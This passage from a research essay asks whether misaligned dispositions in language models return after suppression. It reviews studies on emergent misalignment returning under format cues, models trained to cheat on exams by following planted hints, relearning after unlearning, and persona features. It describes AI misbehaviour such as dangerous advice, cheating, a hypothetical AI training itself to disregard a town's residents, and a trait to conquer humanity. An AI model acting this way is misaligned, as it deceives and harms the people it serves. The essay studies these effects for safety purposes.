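Fear can also return in one test of recovery but not in another. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites experiments in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, prevented renewal but not reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, prevented reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery. In either case, testing only for a form of recovery that the damage prevented would have missed the fear that could still return.

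### Whether any procedure erases the fear

Some researchers have tried to change the original memory instead of adding a competing one. They think recalling a memory makes it unstable until the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation, and that interfering during that period might damage the memory itself. According to *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans*, if the interference worked, renewal and similar procedures should fail to bring the memory back, whereas they can succeed after ordinary extinction. Reconsolidation and extinction are harder to tell apart chemically, because *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* reports that both depend on the same part of the amygdala and share some of their molecular machinery.

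One popular version gives the subject a single reminder of the threat shortly before extinction. *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* tested this in virtual reality on 40 people who had learned to fear one virtual setting but not another. Some got the reminder, and others went straight to extinction. The next day, fear, measured by how strongly each person startled, had returned to a similar extent in both groups, and the reminder made no detectable difference (p = 0.905 for the relevant comparison).

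The returning fear was also less specific than the fear these people had learned. Early in the test, the average startle response was 54.1 in the threatening setting and 54.3 in the safe one. The two averages separated only later, at 49.9 and 46.2, as people calmed down faster in the safe setting.

By contrast, *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports a mouse experiment in which extinguished fear did not return. Thirty days after teaching mice to fear a sound, the experimenters put some of them in an unfamiliar open arena for five minutes, two hours before a reminder and extinction. These mice showed no spontaneous recovery a month later, and no renewal or reinstatement in separate tests. However, the group tested for spontaneous recovery contained only nine mice. The paper describes the result as persistence of the extinction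 memory, and the tests could not distinguish very durable suppression from partial erasure.

The experiments don't settle what happens in a neural network, but they suggest which changes to try. A model with fixed weights doesn't change while stored, so it has no direct counterpart to spontaneous recovery. It can still be used in a new situation, which resembles renewal, and further training can change its weights. In the formula for the two factory sites, a new situation changes the context c and may open the gate, while further training may change the gate itself or the strength k of the rejected value.

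### The same weights in a new situation

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the return of emergent misalignment, which Betley and others had described earlier. In that earlier work, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Such a model may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

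Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The repaired models could pass the usual test, which consists of questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But they misbehaved again when told to format their answers as a Python string, even after training on all 10,000 examples. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, and only the format resembled the insecure code.

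This is much like a rat going back to room A. The repair and the usual test both use ordinary conversation, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the misbehaviour was gone.

Related experiments mixed the two kinds of data from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. In another mixture, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were normal. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

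The mixtures are weaker evidence about suppression than the repair experiment. A model trained on both kinds of data together might learn from the start to misbehave only around fish, and so never have a general tendency to misbehave that could be suppressed. Training on insecure code alone does produce the general tendency, so the repaired models had it before the repair.

The remedies may have weakened the disposition as well as suppressing it when the cue is absent, since Dubiński and colleagues report that misbehaviour also falls when the cue is present. They describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They also suggest that the cue may switch the model to another character, rather than release a disposition suppressed within the same one.

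It would be hard to predict which situations bring back a suppressed disposition, or how strongly. On some questions, models misbehaved most when the training mixture contained a moderate amount of insecure code, and less when it contained more. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra copies to check that this wasn't chance.

The chip designer picked up its concern from human writing, so the situations most like its original training would involve people. A year of work on blueprints might neither change the concern nor test it. A letter from someone in the town would be a better test than more blueprints, because it would resemble the stories and correspondence from which the AI learned to care.

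### Later training on two kinds of misbehaviour

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, gave a model a bad habit, trained the habit away, and then trained the model further to see whether the habit returned. Most of their experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

The first habit was cheating on multiple-choice questions. He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 exam questions. Four fifths of these included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen it, or a snippet of code that appeared to come from the grading program. The model learned to notice the hint partway through its reasoning and give the wrong answer.

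To measure cheating, the researchers asked the model 200 new questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and counted how often it switched from the correct answer to that wrong one when given the hint. After the training, the model got 91 questions right without hints and switched on 64 of those, or 70.3%. The original model switched on 30 of 115, or 26.1%, so the habit wasn't entirely new.

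They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on 1,000 other questions with misleading hints, paired with honest reasoning and correct answers. This cut cheating to 5.9%, well below the original model's rate.

The suppressed model then underwent two kinds of further training, each applied separately. One used 6,000 examples of math and coding problems with worked reasoning, unrelated to hints, and cheating rose to 11.1%. The other used the examples that had originally taught the model to cheat. Cheating rose only to 7.5% after 500 of them, but to 35.5% after 2,000.

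The second habit was the broad misbehaviour that comes from training on insecure code. It had no single trigger that He and colleagues could target, so they suppressed it with 500 general questions and safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 29.5% to 3.83%, then rose to 7.21% after training on 2,000 examples of insecure code and to 14.82% after 18,000. In the experiment with the unrelated reasoning data, the rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%.

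He and colleagues also proposed a method called PEARL. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one question and makes the better ones more likely. Once a model mostly behaves, almost all its answers are good from start to finish, so it gets little practice under GRPO in recovering from a bad start. PEARL provides that practice by taking recorded answers in which the model misbehaved, cutting them off at random points, and having the current model continue from there. Only the continuation counts towards the reward, so the model learns to stop cheating even when it is partway through an answer.

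The table compares the methods on GPT-OSS-20B. For the broad habit, GRPO and PEARL followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Habit and method | Before suppression | Just after | After unrelated data | After the original kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, supervised fine-tuning | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% (2,000 examples) |
| Cheating, GRPO | 70.3% | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% (2,000 examples) |
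| Cheating, PEARL | 70.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% (2,000 examples) |
| Broad misbehaviour, supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 3.83% | 0.88% | 14.82% (18,000 examples) |
| Broad misbehaviour, GRPO | 29.5% | 3.15% | 0.63% | 6.28% (18,000 examples) |
| Broad misbehaviour, PEARL | 29.5% | 1.02% | 0.12% | 1.67% (18,000 examples) |

The rate of misbehaviour just after suppression is a poor predictor of the rate after further training. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO left broad misbehaviour at almost the same level, but after training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, it was more than twice as common in the model with supervised fine-tuning alone. PEARL did far better on broad misbehaviour than on cheating. After 2,000 examples, the PEARL model's rate of cheating was still ten times its starting rate.

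Training on the starts of bad answers does not fully explain PEARL's advantage. When He and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of truncated answers, each followed by a written correction, cheating still returned to 35.4%. More attempts per question don't explain the advantage either. When ordinary GRPO got as many attempts as a stronger version of PEARL, broad misbehaviour reached 1.50% after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL.

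How much a suppressed habit returns can also depend on the model, even when the suppression method and later training are the same. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, after supervised fine-tuning had suppressed cheating, training on unrelated data raised it only from 3.9% to 4.5%. After training on 2,000 of the original examples, the suppression from supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL's.

He et al. ran a small check on whether suppression changes a model's reasoning or only its final answer, since a model might reason its way to the planted answer and then write the correct letter at the last moment. They had another model read the reasoning on 30 questions without the final line. Before suppression, 33% of the correct final answers followed reasoning that was heading for the planted answer. After suppression, the figure was 7% or less for every method. The suppression therefore affected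 more than the final answer, as the models had mostly stopped following the hint in their reasoning too.

### Return or learning afresh

The large increases after training on the original kind of data look like reactivation, but some or all of them could be new learning, because training a model on insecure code would make it misbehave even if it had never done so before. To show that any of the old disposition survived, the model would have to pick up the behavior faster than a model that never had it, just as the man who forgot his childhood Polish had to pick it up faster than his friend.

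When trained on insecure code, a model whose misbehaviour had been suppressed by supervised fine-tuning became misaligned more slowly than the model labelled "Base" in He et al.'s results. Base starts at 1.45% misalignment, so it appears to be the original model, before anyone taught it to misbehave. After 2,000 examples, Base reached 13.31% and the suppressed model 7.21%. After 18,000, Base reached 26.52% and the suppressed model 14.82%.

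That doesn't show that the old disposition was gone, because the suppressed model had also had 500 lessons in safe behaviour, which could have slowed any relearning. A fair comparison would give the original model the same 500 lessons and then train it on the insecure code. If the once-misaligned model still became misaligned faster, some of the old disposition had survived. Without that comparison, these figures measure how well suppression resists retraining, which is what He and colleagues wanted to know, but they don't show whether any of the old disposition was left to reactivate.

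The smaller rise in cheating after training on unrelated data is more informative. The mathematics and coding problems contain no planted hints, so they are unlikely to have taught the model to follow them. Similarly, a rat that freezes after a shock without a tone has had no new lesson about the tone. But even here it isn't clear which disposition returned. The original model followed hints 26.1% of the time, well above the 11.1% measured after the unrelated training. The reasoning data may have partly weakened the suppression, allowing some of the original, milder tendency to return without reviving anything the cheating training had added.

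The encouraging results on the broad habit are also incomplete. He and colleagues tested for it with the standard questions and then with 48 others, which gave similar results. Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models could also do well on the standard questions, but the habit returned when someone asked for a Python string. A model with a rate of 1.67% on ordinary prompts could therefore still have a much higher rate in contexts that look like code.

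### Why unrelated training can undo suppression

Why training on one thing should restore another is puzzling. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in two-layer networks small enough to read the learned rules directly from the weights. Each network learned a logical formula made of several clauses, each representing one piece of knowledge. The network had to answer yes if at least one clause was true. For example, one clause might be true when inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true.

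Kodama and colleagues erased one clause from each network in one of three ways, while keeping the network's ability to recognise the others. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction from the copy's. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause.

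They then trained the erased networks for up to 60 more passes through the data and counted a clause as recovered once the network detected 80% of the inputs that satisfied it.

| Method of erasure | Median passes to recovery, training on the erased clause | Training only on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 passes, but 54% of networks never recovered |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 passes, but 17% never recovered |
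| Distillation | 17 | None recovered |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, many networks recovered the erased clause even though it was absent from their further training. They could do so because erasure had left the encoding of the clause almost unchanged in their weights. The cosine distance between the weights before and after erasure, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for directions at right angles, was at most 0.017. For the distilled networks it was about 1. Of the three methods, only distillation looks like excision, because the distilled networks had built a different internal structure and failed to recover the clause even when it appeared in the further training alongside the others.

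Recovery might still have been luck. If erasure pushes a clause just below the threshold for detection, any random nudge could push it back over. To test this, Kodama and colleagues compared two movements of the weights belonging to each clause: d₀, between the original network and the erased one, and d, between the erased network and the retrained one. They split d into a part parallel to d₀ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

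parallel fraction = ‖d∥‖ / ‖d‖,

where d∥ is the parallel part and the bars mean length. A value of 1 means that all the movement was along the line of erasure. For a clause with four weights, a random direction would average about 0.42. Training on unrelated clauses gave averages between 0.96 and 1.00, so the weights were moving along the path by which they had come.

Kodama and colleagues conclude that the clauses partly share their encoding, so training on the remaining clauses restores the shared parts and brings the erased clause back. This is plausible, but the fraction slightly overstates the support for it. It doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further away. Weights in the same clause also do similar jobs, so training may tend to raise or lower them together whatever the cause, which alone would keep much of the movement on the line.

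This seems to conflict with Samanta and colleagues' finding that training on other features made a silenced feature fade. The difference may depend on whether what was suppressed helps or hinders the network's other functions. Samanta and colleagues' feature B only added noise to the other outputs, so training shrank it. In Kodama and colleagues' networks, some of what the erased clause needed was also useful to the other clauses, so training rebuilt it. A concern for people that shared structure with an AI's understanding of people might be restored whenever further training improved that understanding, while one that only disturbed the AI's estimates of chip yield would be more likely to fade.

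In language models, the wording of the later training also matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They made the model unlearn ten of these authors, so that it could no longer give an author's full name when a question supplied only the place and date of birth. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first set asked other things about those ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, using the same wording as the questions the model could no longer answer.

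After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, questions about the same authors brought back nothing, even though those questions contain the names, but a few updates on similarly worded questions about strangers were enough to restore forgotten names.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is...") and a keyword (the name). The answers to be unlearned all used nearly the same template, so unlearning could succeed largely by making that template unlikely. By their measure, unlearning suppressed the templates more than the names. Further training on the same form of question restored the template, and the model could then complete it with the name it had retained.

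Yoon and colleagues addressed this by rephrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning. Because there was no single template to block, the training had to act on the names directly. After 50 steps of this varied unlearning, the similarly worded questions no longer brought the names back. The model also forgot faster and kept more of its other knowledge. They add that safety training such as DPO, the method that made GPT-2 less toxic, was far more vulnerable to this kind of relearning than methods designed for forgetting.

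Yoon and colleagues found that relearning depends less on shared subject matter than earlier researchers had thought. They attribute part of the earlier impression to unequal amounts of training. When they gave each data set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much of the unlearned material as passages about Harry did.

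Similar form might also explain why reasoning data revived cheating in GPT-OSS-20B. The worked solutions and the exam answers both reach a conclusion step by step, whereas the broad misbehaviour appeared in casual conversation. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and half of their unrelated data was code, which should have resembled the insecure code at least a little.

Both studies concern facts or logical rules, but a value has to steer choices as well as be retrievable. If values behave similarly, an AI that trained itself to ignore people using thousands of near-identical planning reports might mostly have suppressed the report format rather than its concern for people. Later training on other reports of the same kind could then bring that concern back. It would be better for the AI to practise on letters, conversations and stories too, as long as it could foresee the forms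 in which the concern might return.

### A value taught through documents

Compassion for animals is much closer to kindness than cheating or forgotten names are. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a model this compassion and measured how much remained after ordinary further training. They chose animals partly because developers give animals little attention, so other training was less likely to complicate the results.

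They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on roughly 2,500 invented documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news stories. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, and described helpful AI systems as naturally developing empathy for non-human beings, but none contained an instruction to care about animals. The researchers trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

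Both copies then answered 26 test questions. One question describes a marine biologist who has discovered small creatures that signal to each other with light, and who asks whether to bring dozens of them back to the laboratory. Another language model graded the answers on points such as whether they considered the animals' interests and suggested ways to reduce harm. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

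Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The documents' advantage fell from 36.4 percentage points to 6.2 after 2,500 examples (47.9% versus 41.7%). After 5,000, it was 0.5 points (52.2% versus 51.7%) and no longer statistically significant.

Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, both copies' scores rose, and the gap closed because the second copy improved more. The closing gap therefore doesn't establish that the compassion was lost. The test partly rewards skill at answering questions, which instruction training provides. In another experiment, generic instruction training raised an untreated model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. A score of 52.2% thus reflects both compassion and skill at answering questions, in unknown proportions.

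The first copy's early lead may reflect the amount of training more than the form of that training. The documents exposed it to about 5.12 million relevant tokens (words or pieces of words), while the second copy learned from only 0.19 million.

Other results suggest that whether a disposition survives depends on the later training and on what the test measures. In a separate experiment, instruction training greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning from another model's feedback didn't. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared models trained on animal documents with models trained on documents about urban density. The models trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards humans, whom those documents never mentioned, and this difference persisted after instruction training (p = 0.009). They note that another team found more durable effects from such documents,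 possibly because it started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

The later training in this study had other purposes, but it left less of the model's compassion visible. Nobody tried to suppress that value, and the model didn't reject it. This is closer to what would happen to a concern for people if an AI company kept training the model on profitable work and never thought about kindness.

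It is impossible to tell from these scores whether the missing compassion was suppressed or lost. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report no attempt to restore it. They could train both the 5,000-example model and a matching model that had never seen the original documents on a few dozen of them, then check which became compassionate sooner. An even easier test would adapt Dubiński and colleagues' method with the Python string. The model learned its compassion from memos and news stories but was tested with questions from a user. It might still show concern for the animals if asked to finish a memo to an urban planning commission.

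## Whether a change of persona brings a suppressed disposition back

When a model completes a planning memo, it writes as the official who signs it rather than as the Assistant, the persona it uses to answer a user's question. If the model showed compassion for animals in the memo but not in the answer, the change of persona might explain the difference just as well as the change of format.

Marks and colleagues argue in their persona selection model that the Assistant is only one of many characters a network can portray. If so, a value could be dormant simply because the network isn't portraying the character that holds it.

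### Whose value it is

Marks and colleagues give an example in which information stays hidden in a network although no character is hiding it. The network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know who won, but the network still contains the results.

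The chip designer might still have its concern for people but be keeping itself from acting on it. Or the network might have switched to a different character, who never cared about the town and would truthfully report that ignoring it takes no effort.

In the second case it is odd to say that the AI rejects one of its values, because the character making the judgement doesn't have the value. That character is more like a man who disapproves of his brother's drinking than one who disapproves of his own. Even the desires Frankfurt calls external occur in the person who disowns them.

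If values belong to the characters a network portrays rather than to the network itself, a character's rejection of a value has an effect only while the network portrays that character, unless the character uses that time to change the weights.

The boundary between character and network isn't clean, though. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was about to flip a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the pretrained network typically gave the two outcomes about the same probability.

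The Assistant's preferences thus affected lines that weren't its own. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the network has taken on preferences of its own and that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. If preferences can leak, the rejection of a value might leak too, and a character who used to care about people might care less after the Assistant turned against them.

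### Training that brings out another character

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues first produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with the same data and scored alignment from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2 to 67.7, and GPT-4.1's from 93.3 to 41.9. Copies trained on secure code scored 95.7 and 93.6, so the flaws in the code, not fine-tuning itself, caused the drop in these two models.

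Training data other than bad code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. Every subject had this effect. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

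The persona selection model explains the spread by the sort of character who would give such an answer. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. If the user asks for insecure code, the same code is only evidence of obedience. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same code don't become broadly misaligned when the requests are rewritten to ask for insecure code.

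A strict version of this idea treats training as updating probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 1% to its being a saboteur. A careful programmer writes insecure code 5% of the time, and a saboteur does so 90% of the time. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 18, so three of them raise the probability from 1% to 98%. Each secure program divides the odds by 9.5, so three of those bring the probability back down to 6%, and neither character's probability ever reaches zero.

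The strict version can't be right, because on these figures undoing 6,000 insecure programs would take about 7,700 secure ones, and Wang and colleagues needed roughly 120. Real training presumably saturates, so once a network confidently predicts insecure code, another example hardly changes it.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of about 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on bad answers. They then tested what each feature did by adding its direction to the model's activations, a method called steering.

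The feature with the strongest effect responds mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

This character probably existed before the bad training. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, and a score contains far too little information to describe a villain. Their reasoning model sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" persona.

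Safety training hadn't been suppressing the malicious character either, at least in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on bad answers, a version without safety training became about as misaligned as the safety-trained one. Before that fine-tuning, it had scored only 7% for misalignment, mostly because of a few narrow problems, so it was far from malicious by default. The malicious character seems to have been one that earlier training hadn't selected.

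The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the model's measured misalignment was still 0%. In the model with one gate, the gate would have opened slightly, but not far enough to change a choice. A value could likewise become more active in an AI for some time before anyone saw it affect the AI's behavior.

### How the good behaviour came back

The reverse change matters more for the chip designer, because there the displaced character is the decent one. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After about 120 of these, its misalignment was 0.1%, and the remainder was a single ambiguous answer. (The paper counts 35 steps of four examples, which would make 140. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work,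 gives 30 steps, 120 examples and 0%.)

Either the old disposition had been dormant and came back, or the model learned to behave well a second time. The second explanation is hard to believe because the training examples were programs, which contain nothing about how to answer a person who needs money quickly. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment after 35 steps. Whatever produced the decent answers must therefore have been in the network already.

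The Assistant that returned may not have been the original, though. Pretraining supplies many decent characters, and a few good programs might have selected a different one. The difference might not matter to someone in the town, but it could be tested by giving the same 120 programs to the pretrained network before it was made into an assistant. If that network then behaved equally well, the quick recovery would not be evidence that the original Assistant had survived.

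OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a test that involves no retraining. It looks at the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is normally most active at the marker that opens each of the Assistant's messages. When the researchers steered the misaligned models with this feature, the rates of misalignment and incoherent answers both fell below 1% in every model.

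The change was too small to supply everything the model needed, as it was when Samanta and colleagues restored an old bias in their small network, so the rest must have survived the bad training. This result is the best evidence here that a benign disposition can be displaced and still be available.

But the disposition that steering brings back may not be kindness. The feature responds to explanatory writing. Strengthening it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it makes them whimsical. Many of the best features for restoring good behaviour also caused little misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model, which suggests that they counteract the villain persona rather than produce good motives. If steering brought back a helpful consultant persona in the chip designer, the system might still give clear, practical advice on clearing the town.

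The recovery was incomplete in other ways. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original subject may reverse more of the earlier fine-tuning, while training in another subject mainly suppresses its spread. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps.

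Steering has since worked in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that bad training suppressed features tied to the assistant's identity in four open models. Steering single features brought misaligned models almost back to normal, and steering aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

They also searched a million web documents for the text that most activated these features, and found stories of villains and domination. Training on those stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on stories about a character apparently does less to bring it out than training on answers the character would give. By analogy, training an AI on many novels about kind people might not make it kinder, although nobody has tested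 this.

### Whether the other characters survive

Costa and Vicente doubt the assumption made so far, that training selects from a fixed set of characters. They propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the network's ability to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent, and they call this persona-model collapse. If they are right, a character that the network stops portraying may not be fully recoverable.

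Models from four families answered 30 questions about moral judgement as each of 100 characters. They answered each question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the share of its answers at the extremes of the scale (0 or 5) rose from 19% to 73%.

The characters played by the model trained on insecure code had also become less consistent. For 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, the model gave answers at least four points apart when asked more than once. This happened for none of the combinations in the original model and for two in the copy trained on secure code.

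General damage doesn't explain this. None of the four families became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test. The GPT-4o trained on insecure code got all 300 answers right on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

Costa and Vicente then measured how many directions the characters occupied in the activations of one model, Qwen3. They used the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

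where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the characters differ equally along four directions, PR is 4. If nearly all of their differences lie along one, PR is close to 1. The ratio was lower after training on insecure code than in either the original model or the copy trained on secure code, most clearly in the last layers.

However, much of the damage also occurs with ordinary fine-tuning. A measure of answer stability fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. For GPT-4o, the share of extreme answers rose to 48% even with secure code. With three other harmful data sets and gentler training, the differences between characters' average answers grew by only 4% to 16%, and several of those increases were small compared with their margins of error.

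Another possible explanation is that the model is portraying an actor who plays the personas. Marks and colleagues suggest that a network may sometimes portray an actor who in turn plays the Assistant. A malicious actor asked to play a retired teacher might do it carelessly or as a caricature, and its teacher would give extreme and unstable answers. The lookup task shows that the model can follow instructions, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. The drop in the participation ratio doesn't rule it out either, since one actor's manner might make all its roles look more alike.

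Giving the questionnaire to a model retrained on Wang and colleagues' 120 secure programs would help. If the shades of opinion returned along with the good behaviour, the characters were intact and the villain had been portraying them badly. If only the Assistant recovered, the other characters had been weakened. For the chip designer, that might mean a kind character could still return, but in a cruder form that cared about people in general with little sense of what any of them wanted.

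### What brings out a hidden trait

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Behavioral Couplings* that training on one trait can bring out another that no test had revealed. They invented three characters with two unrelated traits each, wrote 1,000 documents about each character, and trained models on the documents mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends.

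After this, none of the models showed the second trait in any of 100 test answers per character. Hahm and colleagues then trained them on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only the first trait. The second trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model trained to explain science like a rubber duck started telling users to let their friendships go.

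Models given the same lessons without the documents didn't show the second trait at all. This comparison, which the experiments on insecure code lacked, establishes that the documents had a lasting effect that ordinary behaviour didn't reveal.

A prompt alone, without further training, could bring out the second trait. Hahm and colleagues told one group of models to show the first trait, without mentioning the second. They trained another group on a trait similar to the first but absent from the documents, such as a love of cats instead of owls. The table gives the rate of the second trait in each case.

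| Character | Traits in the documents | Second trait after a prompt for the first | Second trait after training on a similar trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls, loves acacia trees | 56% | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics, wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 0% (artificial intelligence), 10% (chemistry) |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck, discourages friendships | 45% | 4% and 0% (two other styles) |

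Tests with cats and eagles would have shown little sign of the acacia trees. Two traits can also be connected through a third. When a second set of documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, a model trained only on the rubber-duck style recommended whisky in 64% of answers, though no document mentioned ducks and whisky together.

The models had read about these traits but never shown them, so none was a value that a model had acted on and then suppressed. Still, the results suggest where the chip designer's concern might come from if it returned. In human writing, people who listen patiently or write warm letters often care about others. If the AI trained itself to write warmer letters to its suppliers, it might also develop some concern for the town.

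How far a trait spreads from one subject to another turns out to be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter, each time in a single subject, and compared how often the trait appeared in that subject and in others. They found that

z(other subject) ≈ α + β · z(trained subject),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the trait and on the two subjects.

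Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that answers half of the medical questions unsafely would then answer 31% of the home-repair questions unsafely. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to 54%, or to only 42% if β were 0.3.

For a given pair of subjects, models of different sizes and makers fell on roughly the same line. Longer training or a higher learning rate mostly moved a model along that line, so developers could use these settings to limit the spread only by teaching the trait less well. Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model's results from the other four more accurately for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) than for unsafe advice (0.67).

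The line did change with which layers were trained. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the trait was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject.

Mukherjee and colleagues taught models a trait rather than suppressing one, but suppression may well spread in a similar way. In that case, an AI that trained only its last layers to ignore people in factory plans might still care about people in letters. Training its earlier layers would do more to suppress that concern everywhere. This would be worth testing on the repaired models whose bad behaviour returned when someone asked for a Python string.

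### Long conversations and other languages

A network can also leave its usual character during a conversation without being trained or asked to. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the activations that tracks how strongly a model is portraying the Assistant. They call it the Assistant Axis. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved models away from the Assistant's end of the axis, and the models then behaved less like the Assistant.

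The axis also exists in the pretrained networks, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Later training appears to have placed the Assistant in a region that was already there, and a conversation can draw the model out of it. A long and painful correspondence with people about to lose their homes might draw the chip designer further out than one polite letter would. Drift could just as easily produce a character worse than the Assistant, since moving away from the Assistant doesn't necessarily make a model kinder.

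Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to stop models from adopting particular personas. They count a persona as unlearned if the model hardly shows it even when instructed to. The model may still be able to describe the persona.

Their measure is called Target Forgetting. Another model scores each answer from 0 (no sign of the persona) to 4 (the persona dominates), and

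Target Forgetting = 25 × (4 − average score).

A model with an average of 1 scores 75, and one that never shows the persona scores 100. Before any unlearning, a small Llama model told to be impolite scored 3.7, so it was almost as rude as the scale allows.

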